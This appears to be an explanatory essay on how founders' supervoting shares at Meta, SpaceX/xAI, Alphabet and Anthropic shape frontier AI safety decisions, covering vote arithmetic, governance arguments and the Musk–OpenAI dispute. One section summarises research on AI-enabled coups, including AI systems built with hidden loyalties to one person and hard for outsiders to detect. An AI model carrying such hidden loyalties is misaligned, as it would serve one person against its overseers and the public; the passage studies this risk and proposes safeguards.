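# Founder and controlling-shareholder power over frontier AI safety decisions

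## How share votes become control, and who holds them

At several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability), one founder or a small group of founders has enough votes to choose the directors and outvote all other shareholders combined. Mark Zuckerberg has this power at Meta. Elon Musk has it at SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have it jointly at Alphabet, Google's parent company. At Anthropic, seven co-founders share a weaker form of this power with a body of outside trustees.

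The power of founders and controlling shareholders matters for AI safety because developers still set many of their own limits. A safety commitment is a developer's promise to test, limit, delay or withhold a model because of the harm it could do. Keeping such a promise can reduce a company's revenue or its lead over a rival, and where no law requires it, someone inside the company has to decide whether to keep it. Corporate law and the company's charter, the founding document that sets the rights of each kind of share, determine who decides.

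### From a share to a safety decision

Shareholders elect directors but hardly ever vote on whether to train or release a model. The directors appoint the chief executive and can remove one who loses their confidence. The chief executive and other senior managers decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. A shareholder who wants a model held back therefore has to work through the directors and managers, and the one strong tool is the power to replace the directors.

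A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough voting power to decide shareholder votes, including the election of directors. More than half of the voting power is always enough. Controlling shareholders seldom need to use this power, because directors know who can replace them and usually find out what that person or group wants before acting.

At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive and chairs the board, so the directors who are supposed to supervise him hold their seats with his consent. Investors complained in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that, under SpaceX's charter, Musk can lose his posts only if he votes against himself. Nasdaq, where SpaceX trades, normally requires a majority of independent directors but exempts any "controlled company". SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),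 filed for its stock-market listing, that it would rely on the exemption. It must still have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, but that committee mainly oversees the accounts, not model testing.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders, so they may not simply follow orders from the person who elected them. Controlling shareholders sometimes owe this duty too. It constrains a founder who wants to take money out of the company, but it does much less for safety. People outside the company whom a model might injure generally have no claim, because the duty is not owed to them, and a director who approves a hasty release after a proper discussion has probably not breached it.

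A public benefit corporation is a partial answer to that problem. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and affected people alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) describes this corporate structure as legal cover for leaders to pursue goals other than making money, which seems about right. The structure widens what directors may consider but doesn't determine who elects them, so Anthropic added separate arrangements for electing directors.

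### How a small stake becomes a majority

In the simplest company, each share carries one vote, so a founder who sells most of the shares loses control. With dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others, so a founder can sell most of the shares and keep control. People use the term even when there are more than two classes. Founders and insiders normally hold the supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each, usually ten, while the public buys shares with one vote each.

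The result is a gap between votes and cash-flow rights, which are a holder's fraction of the company's profits and value. The size of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of the company's equity, all of it in supervoting shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. For each share in the company, the founder casts *ka* votes and the others cast 1 − *a*. The founder's share of the votes is then

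**ka / (ka + 1 − a)**

A founder whose shares carry *k* votes each, while all other shares carry one, needs 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity to hold half the votes. With ten votes a share, that is one eleventh of the equity, or 9.1%. A founder with 20% of the equity would have 71% of the votes. With twenty votes a share, the stake needed for half the votes falls to 4.8%.

If a founder just above the 9.1% line holds back a model for safety reasons and the delay reduces the company's value by $11 billion, the founder loses about $1 billion. The other shareholders lose about $10 billion and cannot stop the delay. The founder can therefore honour an expensive commitment mostly at other people's expense, but can also race ahead on a project the other shareholders think reckless, leaving them with ten elevenths of the loss if it goes wrong. Much of the disagreement about founder control is about which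 of these founders are more likely to do.

These structures used to be unusual in the United States. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that the fraction of American stock-market listings with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led, venture-backed technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, 41% of all listings and 15 of the 31 technology listings. Both use records kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter. Adams and Ferreira exclude some companies, including those whose shares traded at $5 or less in the first month, which may explain the difference.

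### The SpaceX figures

The formula is harder to apply to real companies. Press reports, for example, have put Musk's stake in SpaceX at anything from 40% to 50% of the company. SpaceX has two classes of voting stock. Class A, which the public buys, has one vote a share, and Class B has ten. When the company filed for its listing on 20 May 2026, investingLive (2026) reported that Musk had 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes.

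The share counts behind those percentages appear in SpaceX's amended filing of 3 June, which describes holdings on 1 May, before the company sold any stock to the public. Musk had 849 million Class A shares and 5,569 million Class B shares. The totals were 6,933 million Class A and 5,953 million Class B, if the Class B total includes the shares Musk could buy at once under stock options. Counting ten votes for each Class B share:

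- Musk's votes: 849 million + (10 × 5,569 million) = 56,540 million
- All votes: 6,933 million + (10 × 5,953 million) = 66,460 million
- Musk's share: 56,540 / 66,460 = 85.1%

The simple formula gives 91% for Musk's number of shares. The true figure is lower because some of his shares carry only one vote each and other insiders own some of the Class B stock.

By the same counts, Musk holds 49.8% of the equity. Yet The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported on 21 April that he had about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, and Adams and Ferreira also give about 42% for his cash-flow rights. The higher figure includes 350 million shares that he had the option to buy but had not bought, and 1,302 million performance shares that he keeps only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and also meets other targets.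 SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the target for a billion of these performance shares as a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The target for the rest is data centres beyond Earth with 100 terawatts of computing capacity.

Without options and performance shares, Musk owned 42.4% of SpaceX outright on 1 May, before the listing. His stake was about 50% when counting everything that securities rules required SpaceX to treat as his. Without the options and performance shares, he held 80% of the votes, close to the 79% in the April report.

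| What the count includes | Date | Votes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including options and performance shares | 1 May 2026, before the listing | 85.1% | 49.8% |
| Neither options nor performance shares | 1 May 2026, before the listing | 80.1% | 42.4% |
| Performance shares but no options | June 2026, after the listing | 82.3% | 46.1% |
| Neither, for equity only | June 2026, after the listing | n/a | about 40% |

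Musk's share of the votes after the listing is best put at 82.3%. SpaceX gave that figure for the case in which the banks running the sale took up their option on extra shares, and Adams and Ferreira record that they did. It includes his performance shares because he can already vote them. He has met none of their conditions and may never own them outright, so they separate votes from money about as completely as a charter can.

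Issuing more Class A stock does little to reduce Musk's voting control. SpaceX disclosed deals to buy the coding company Cursor and radio spectrum from EchoStar, which together could add about 706 million Class A shares at the listing price. That would increase the total stock by 5% but lower Musk's share of the votes only from 82.3% to about 81.4%.

Musk can keep control of SpaceX's board without a majority of all votes, as long as he owns most of the Class B shares. Class B holders, voting as a separate class, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and keep that right as long as any Class B share exists. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and most Class B shares convert to ordinary Class A shares when their owner sells. The class will therefore tend to shrink, and Musk's portion of it to grow, as other insiders sell. The vote formula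 understates this kind of control, because a very small block of Class B shares could in principle keep choosing most of the board.

### Who can elect the board

Meta is closer to the textbook case. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of its ten-vote Class B stock, according to a filing by the investor coalition ICCR (2026). A shareholder proposal on PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts him at 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the equity, and the formula gives 60% for a 13% stake. Meta's report of its 27 May 2026 meeting, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha (2026), implies a total of about 5.62 billion votes. *Meta AGM Results* credits Zuckerberg with 3.42 billion of them, or about 61%.

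Page and Brin together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in early 2025, mainly through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither had a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome.

Anthropic is hard to classify because two bodies choose its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders' vehicle, the Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's stock nor the Founder LLC's share has any claim on profits. The trust appears to control the board, and the founders nearly everything else that shareholders decide. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company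 and can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

Anthropic's founders also differ from Musk and Zuckerberg in that their votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder has about 240 million shares, and that another block of 846.8 million makes up about 5% of the company. That implies that each founder owned roughly 1.4% before the listing, and the seven together 10%. (Weinberg and Pau's source put the stake of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at roughly 2% in August, but the share counts are the better guide.) If the founders had ten-vote shares instead, and everyone else had one vote per share, a 10% stake would have given them about 53% of the votes, so the special share gains them nothing at the start. But all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them.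 Ten-vote shares would then give them only 17% of the votes, while the Founder LLC will still have 50.1%.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and this right does not depend on owning a majority of the stock. No founder controls OpenAI through shares.

| Company | Who can elect the board | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% (May 2026) | roughly 13% |
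| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | slightly over half (early 2025) | a small minority |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | 82.3% (June 2026) | about 40%, or 46% with performance shares |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust for most directors; Founder LLC for the others | Founder LLC 50.1% of general votes; the trust generally votes only on its own directors | none for either body; the seven founders about 10% in person (before the November 2026 listing) |
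| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | a right of appointment, separate from share votes | about 26% (October 2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Mistral, DeepSeek | no comparable disclosure | not public | not public |

The companies in the last row are private, so they do not have to publish the kind of ownership table that SpaceX and Anthropic produced when they listed. Some of them may well be under tighter personal control than any company in the rows above, but outsiders have no reliable way to check.

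### What people disagree about

Very little of this is in dispute, but people disagree about whether anyone should hold such power. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) summarises the usual argument about dual-class shares, in which supporters want founders protected from short-term market pressure and critics object that insiders escape accountability. Both sides are mostly thinking about investors. An investor who dislikes Musk's 82% can decline to buy the stock or demand a lower price, but someone harmed by a badly tested model never had that choice. Critics who are concerned about such harm object that a few people are making the decision for everyone else. Moving votes from a founder to pension funds would not satisfy them, because it would only change which private parties decide.

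Others think founder control should be judged against the realistic alternative. If Zuckerberg lost his extra votes, the other shareholders would gain the power to choose Meta's board. Whether Meta's safety commitments became stronger would depend on what those shareholders wanted and how closely they paid attention. Adams and Ferreira note that separating voting power from financial stake can give a founder with a good idea room to pursue it, but the same charter terms also protect founders with bad ideas. They conclude that there has to be some way to replace a controller whose judgment proves inferior.

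Their standard is who runs the company best. The test for a safety commitment is narrower and in some ways harsher, because it asks what each possible holder of the votes would do when keeping the promise becomes expensive. A person can believe that no individual should have Musk's or Zuckerberg's power and still prefer a cautious founder to shareholders who want the model released this quarter. Someone else might trust neither and want a mission guardian, a person or body with power over the company who answers to the company's stated purpose rather than its investors.

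## The case against leaving the decisions to a few individuals

People who think no individual should control a frontier developer make four main arguments. A controlling founder's incentives differ from everyone else's. One person makes more mistakes than a group. The people at risk had no part in choosing the founder. And control over very capable AI might give that person control over a country. A critic can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and they do not all support the same remedy.

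### What the founder gains and who pays

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the standard account of the incentive problem. It defines a small-minority controller as someone who controls a company while owning less than 15% of its equity. Zuckerberg, who owns roughly 13% of Meta, fits this definition, but Musk, who owns about 40% of SpaceX, does not.

In a company with no controlling shareholder, the chief executive usually owns very little stock, but shareholders can remove a chief executive who performs badly. Nobody can remove an owner with most of the equity, but that owner also bears most of the financial loss from a bad decision. Someone who controls a company with only a small share of its equity cannot be removed by the other shareholders either, and bears only a small part of the loss.

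Suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of the company and is considering a project that would reduce its value by *V*. The project also gives the founder a private benefit *B*, which the other shareholders do not share. The founder's own loss is only *aV*, so the project is worth doing, for the founder, whenever

**B > aV**

With a 13% stake and a $10 billion loss, *aV* is $1.3 billion. If the private benefit is worth $2 billion to the founder, he comes out $700 million ahead while the other shareholders lose $8.7 billion. Dividing *B* by *a* gives the largest loss that a founder would accept for a given benefit, here $1 billion:

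| Holder | Share of equity | Largest company loss worth accepting for a $1 billion benefit |
|---|---|---|
| An owner with half the company | 50% | $2 billion |
| Elon Musk at SpaceX | about 40% | $2.5 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | roughly 13% | $7.7 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders together, before the listing | about 10% | $10 billion |
| The same seven after their pledged gifts | about 2% | $50 billion |

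The Anthropic rows are only a rough guide, because those founders do not elect most of the board. The table does show how quickly the problem grows as a founder's stake becomes small. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) planned a new share structure that would have let Zuckerberg keep control with about 4.3% of the equity. With that stake, he would have come out ahead despite the same $10 billion loss if he gained more than $430 million from the decision. The company dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued.

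Bebchuk and Kastiel also count non-financial private benefits, including a founder's legacy and reputation and the satisfaction of moving the world in a direction the founder favours. For someone who already has more money than he can spend, being the first to build a machine more capable than any person might be worth far more than $1.3 billion.

Independent directors are supposed to check a controlling shareholder's decisions, but the controller can interview candidates until agreeable ones turn up, and can replace any who later refuse to go along (Bebchuk and Kastiel 2026, *Controllers Unbound*). Directors know this, so they may be reluctant to refuse.

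The losses described so far fall on investors, but a release can also harm people outside the company, and neither the founder nor the other investors count that harm when they work out what they would gain. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the company $2 billion and do $20 billion of expected harm to everyone else. A founder who owns 13% of the company would gain $260 million and the other shareholders would gain $1.74 billion, so all of them would want the release. Taking away the founder's extra votes would bring the company's decisions closer to its investors' interests, but it would not make this release any less likely. Lawsuits and fines could make the company pay for some of the harm, but it cannot pay more than it has, so it would cover the smallest share of the largest harms.

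It is unclear how much damage these incentives do in practice. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite studies of American dual-class companies in which a wider gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity was associated with lower company value, higher pay for chief executives and more acquisitions that lost money for shareholders. Adams and Ferreira surveyed such research in 2008 and again in 2026, and found it inconclusive both times. The results depended on how researchers measured the gap, and few of the earlier studies could show that unequal votes had caused the low value. In Adams and Ferreira's own data, chief executives of dual-class companies did not stay in office longer than others. These studies measure outcomes for investors, not safety, and a company can sometimes do well for its investors by testing its models less.

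A more serious difficulty for the critics is that a founder who badly wants to avoid a catastrophe also has a private benefit from moving the world in a favoured direction, and a founder with a small stake bears little of the financial cost of pursuing it. The incentive argument therefore works best against founders whose private aims are already suspect, and critics need a different argument to object to a well-meaning founder.

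### How often one person gets it wrong

A founder can want the best for everyone and still misjudge a model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take an important step alone. Each member estimates, with some random error, whether the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step will go ahead if even one member overrates it enough, which they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few rabbits could do little harm.

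If each of *N* members wrongly goes ahead with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If five developers, none of them reckless, each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors overlap and the true figure would be lower. If all five always reached the same answer, it would be 10%.

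The unilateralist's curse is, however, an incomplete argument against founder control. The curse depends on how many developers can act alone, and replacing each developer's founder with a committee doesn't change that number. Bostrom and colleagues even show that a group can remove the bias by letting one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone. Taken alone, the curse is a reason to want fewer developers, which would leave any remaining founder with more power. It counts against founder control only if one person is also a worse judge than several people.

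The usual reason for thinking so is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If every member of a group is right more than half the time, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right more often than any one of them. Suppose a founder wrongly judges a dangerous model safe 20% of the time. Now suppose that the founder and four directors vote, and that each of them errs equally often. The majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong:

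**10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.058**

When a five-member majority decides instead of a lone founder, the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. Across five independent developers, the chance that at least one wrongly releases the model falls from 67% to 26%.

Most of this gain depends on the directors thinking for themselves, and it disappears quickly when they do not:

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong release |
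|---|---|
| The founder alone | 20% |
| Majority of five, all independent | 5.8% |
| Majority of five, with one director who always follows the founder | 10.4% |
| Majority of five, with two directors who always follow the founder | 20% |
| Majority of five who all share one view, right or wrong, on half of all decisions | 12.9% |

If two directors on a five-member board always vote with the founder, the three form a majority, and the board will be wrong as often as the founder would be alone. Every director at Meta and SpaceX serves with the founder's consent, so adding directors may do very little. Voting can also increase errors. If commercial pressure leads each of the five to misjudge dangerous models 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time.

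Critics have another reason to distrust founders' judgment in particular. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people never gain the ability to take a risky step because they decided early on that it was unwise. Those who can take it will therefore tend to be people who rated it highly. By the same reasoning, the founders of frontier developers are probably not a fair sample of informed opinion about whether to build frontier AI.

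Some defenders of founder control answer that a founder wants to live and has the power to stop a dangerous project. In a large bureaucracy, stopping a project may require agreement from dozens of people, each of whom sees only part of the danger and has a career to protect. A founder with a majority of the votes can stop it quickly. This is a good reply when the danger is obvious, but it is much weaker when the evidence is mixed, because a founder who believes a model is safe has no reason to stop.

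Individual control also makes developers differ more from one another, since each follows one person's temperament. A cautious founder cannot undo the damage done by a reckless one, because a single developer can push the whole field forward by releasing a stronger model but holds back only itself by pausing. A mixture of cautious and reckless founders could therefore be more dangerous than a set of moderately careful committees. People who expect disaster on the present course draw the opposite conclusion, since more variation gives at least some chance that a developer will do something different. Which side is right depends on how bad the present course is, which is itself disputed.

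The historical record does not settle the question either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who acted against the views of nearly everyone around them, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better. Ellsberg is also an odd precedent for a controlling founder, because he had no authority over the institution he exposed. His nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a dissenting employee.

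A founder who took the unilateralist's curse seriously could correct for it without giving up any votes, by demanding stronger evidence before going ahead. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where estimates have a typical error of one unit, a lone decision-maker could act on any estimated benefit above zero, but each of four decision-makers should act only if the estimate is at least one unit. The weakness of this approach is that the founders who most need to make the correction are the least likely to do so.

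### People who never chose the founder

Even a founder with excellent judgment and no selfish aims would face an objection about legitimacy, because the people who would suffer from a bad decision had no say in who makes it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which three parties could take some step, two of them favour it, and nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They think it might be morally better to count the views of everyone affected, though they leave the question open. At a company with a controlling founder, the decision can rest on one person's opinion instead of two votes out of three.

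This objection applies to more than supervoting shares. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. He found no clear statement in Anthropic's prospectus of who would make that decision there. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, called choosing five people to oversee such decisions at Anthropic "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A company with a controlling founder takes the same gamble on one person, often with no end date.

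The natural reply is that the public does not elect the heads of drug companies or airlines either. It controls them through laws that apply whoever owns the shares, and voters can replace the people who write those laws. On this view, someone worried about legitimacy should ask for laws on testing and release rather than changes in who owns the shares. That is mostly right, since other shareholders have no public mandate either.

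But the reply holds only if the laws exist. A drug company's founder cannot decide how much testing a new medicine needs, because a regulator decides that. Where legislatures have not set comparable limits for AI, a founder who chooses how long to test a model is making public policy. The objection therefore applies until legislation reduces that power.

### Control of a company and control of a country

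Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could help a few people seize power illegitimately, even in an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems could do that work and obeyed one person, refusal would constrain that person much less.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by the research organisation Forethought of a report it published, gives three reasons for concern. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty that outsiders would struggle to detect. A few people could have sole access to the strongest systems. The summary names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

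If AI replaced much of a company's staff, one of the remaining internal checks would be a board that can dismiss the chief executive. A controlling founder who is also chief executive has already removed that check. Such a founder would also decide whether the company adopts many of the safeguards that Forethought recommends, including audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and access for several independent groups to the same capabilities. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but says that no leader could remove some of the others alone, such as government oversight.

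Sceptics can fairly reply that the argument requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, cyber operations and weapons development, and a state that fails to respond in time. Taking votes from Musk or Zuckerberg would also leave most of the danger in place, because a hired chief executive with the right access could attempt the same thing, and so could a head of state. Forethought's summary warns against concentrating AI development in a single government project for this reason, unless other dangers make that necessary.

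The argument is therefore stronger as a case for limiting what anyone at a developer can do alone than as a case against dual-class shares. Founders also have a reason to accept such limits, because a rival might end up in charge instead of them.

### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

Fear that one person would control OpenAI divided its founders in 2017. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as its largest backer. By the summer of 2017, he and three co-founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computing. They then had to decide who would control the company, and therefore any artificial general intelligence (AGI) it developed. AGI was their term for AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking.

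OpenAI (2024) published the emails while Musk was suing it, under headings that favour its side. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the central exchange from the court record without OpenAI's commentary. The two versions match on every important point.

According to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, Musk insisted on owning 50–60% of the equity. In September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have a seat. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's commentary quotes those words but omits the end of the sentence, where Musk added that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to about 12 members, or 16 if it ended up making decisions of the greatest importance. His four seats would be a quarter of a 16-member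 board.

Under Musk's terms, however, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. His four appointees could therefore have blocked any newcomer, so the dilution he was promising depended partly on their consent.

On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced Sutskever and Brockman that it mattered a great deal to him. They reminded him of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and thought it unwise to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

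They also rejected the idea that they could protect themselves by threatening to leave, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who walked out. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him why the title of chief executive meant so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

The email is also unusually good evidence of how deference works. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had kept quiet because they feared damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. The prospect of financial returns within two or three years had also influenced them. By their own account, they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman held out. Two of the most capable people in the field understood the stakes and nearly agreed anyway. A director who owes a seat to the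 founder would probably find it harder to object.

Musk replied the same day that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Up to $150 billion was at stake, according to NPR (Ruwitch, 2026), and it would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and both sides told the jury about the 2017 negotiations.

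Musk did not deny wanting control. He testified that he was providing almost all the money, so "it seems like initial control would make sense", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He maintained that this control would have been temporary. That is a reasonable position for an investor, and the full text of his 2017 email supports his account of what he intended.

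Altman's testimony on 12 May was mostly about whether to believe that intention. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his claim that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his own control to the early period. Altman recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman also told the court that leaders of successful startups rarely give up power, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

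Altman had obvious reasons to describe Musk this way, since he was a defendant and Musk runs a competitor. The answer about the children rests on Altman's memory of a conversation, whereas the emails recorded the worry about absolute control at the time. Still, the inheritance question is worth asking any controlling founder, because an heir who receives the votes may not share the founder's skill or aims.

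Musk's lawyer then questioned Altman's honesty, first asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so. Former directors had testified that they fired him in November 2023 over concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. He returned five days later. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, criticised both men in video testimony, saying that Musk had created chaos among senior executives and that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. An OpenAI employee recalled Musk insulting him for questioning Musk's plans for AGI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The testimony supported the general case against relying on one person more than it showed which of the two was the safer choice.

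OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's terms in 2017 would have been dangerous. Musk said he would appeal. Through SpaceX, he now has more lasting control over xAI, the rival he founded in 2023, than he asked for in writing at OpenAI.

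## The case that founder control protects safety commitments

Defenders of founder control fear that if nobody held a majority of the votes, thousands of shareholders could each want the company to keep a costly promise and still act in ways that lead it to break that promise. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call this amoral drift, the tendency of a company with many small owners to drop costly ethical conduct that most of them would support. They wrote about pollution and guns, but the argument applies to safety commitments with few changes.

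### Why well-meaning shareholders sell to a reckless buyer

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company should make as much money as law and ethical custom allow, and leave charity to its shareholders. Hart and Zingales think he was right about charity, since shareholders can give away their own dividends, but wrong about cases where the same act produces both the profit and the harm, and nobody can cheaply undo the harm. A shareholder who dislikes Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings may achieve much less by spending her dividends on gun control than Walmart would by stopping the sales. The same is true of an AI model that helps someone build a weapon.

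Suppose a careful AI developer is worth 100. A buyer believes the company would be worth 110 if it skipped most of its testing. Skipping those tests would cause 50 of harm to people outside the company. The buyer offers 105 and warns that shareholders who refuse will later have to sell for little more than 100.

A shareholder with 0.1% of the company gains about 0.005 by accepting the bid. Refusing helps outsiders only if the bid fails because she withheld her shares, and the chance of that might be 1 in 10,000. Since the harm to outsiders is 50, she can expect to prevent 50/10,000, or 0.005, by refusing. She will refuse only if she cares about harm to strangers as much as about her own money. The other small shareholders face the same choice, so the bid succeeds even if most of them would have voted against it.

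Suppose a founder has a majority of the votes and 12% of the equity. He would gain 0.6 from a sale, but by refusing he would block it and prevent the full harm of 50. He refuses if preventing a dollar of harm to others is worth more than 1.2 cents to him.

In general, a holder with a fraction *a* of the equity refuses when the weight she puts on harm to others is greater than

**ag / (qH)**

where *g* is the gain in the price of the whole company, *q* is the chance that her choice decides the outcome, and *H* is the harm. The founder has 120 times as much money at stake as the small shareholder, which makes refusing harder, but he is 10,000 times as likely to decide the outcome.

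Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their shareholding. This changes these numbers, because the founder then counts 12% of the harm and the small shareholder counts 0.1%.

| Who decides | Own gain from the sale | Weight needed to refuse, counting all the harm | Weight needed to refuse, counting harm in proportion to stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of 0.1%, choosing whether to sell her shares | 0.005 | 1 | 1,000 |
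| The same holder, voting as if hers were the deciding vote | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Founder with 12% of the equity and a majority of the votes | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.1 |

On either way of counting the harm, the founder is far more likely than the small shareholder to refuse to sell. But a founder who gives the harm a low enough weight will also sell. If he counts all the harm but gives it a weight of only 0.01, it amounts to a loss of 0.5 for him, which is less than the 0.6 he would gain.

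The buyer could also pay the founder more per share than the other shareholders. Legal scholars treat selling control at a premium as an ordinary right of a controlling shareholder, although some charters restrict it. Buying the other 88% of the company at the offer price costs 92.4, so a buyer who expects the company to be worth 110 could pay up to 17.6 for the founder's 12%. At that price, the founder's gain would rise from 0.6 to 5.6, and he would need a weight of 0.112 to refuse, about nine times as much as before. He could also drop the testing himself, without a buyer, and keep control.

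The middle row of the table is a problem for defenders of founder control. A small shareholder who would sell to the reckless buyer might well vote against the sale, because her vote matters only when it decides the result, and then she would be responsible for what followed. Amoral drift is therefore a reason to give someone a decisive choice, but that person need not be the founder. Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares among the ways a founder can keep a company "clean", with Google and Facebook as examples, but they warn that such companies have their own governance problems. They recommend letting shareholders vote on company policy instead.

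A defender of founder control can reply that the people who care about the harm mostly do not cast the votes. By Hart and Zingales' figures, institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 60% of American public equity and households only 27%. Many fund managers believe the law requires them to vote for whatever raises the share price, and this belief can decide votes even if, as Hart and Zingales think, it is mistaken.

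The takeover argument is also somewhat dated. Delaware courts have made it hard for bidders to threaten holdouts with a much lower price, and a common defence, the poison pill, in effect forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales accept that the drift may therefore be weaker. But AI developers still receive takeover bids. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman rejected it at once.

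Any remaining drift tends to be away from safety testing. Someone who bought the reckless company for 110 and restored its testing would own a company worth 100, so even a rich person who wanted the testing done would prefer that somebody else lose the 10. Defenders of founder control can fairly argue that a careful company is easier to lose than to get back, and that this justifies some protection while it is still careful.

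### A strategy that investors cannot judge

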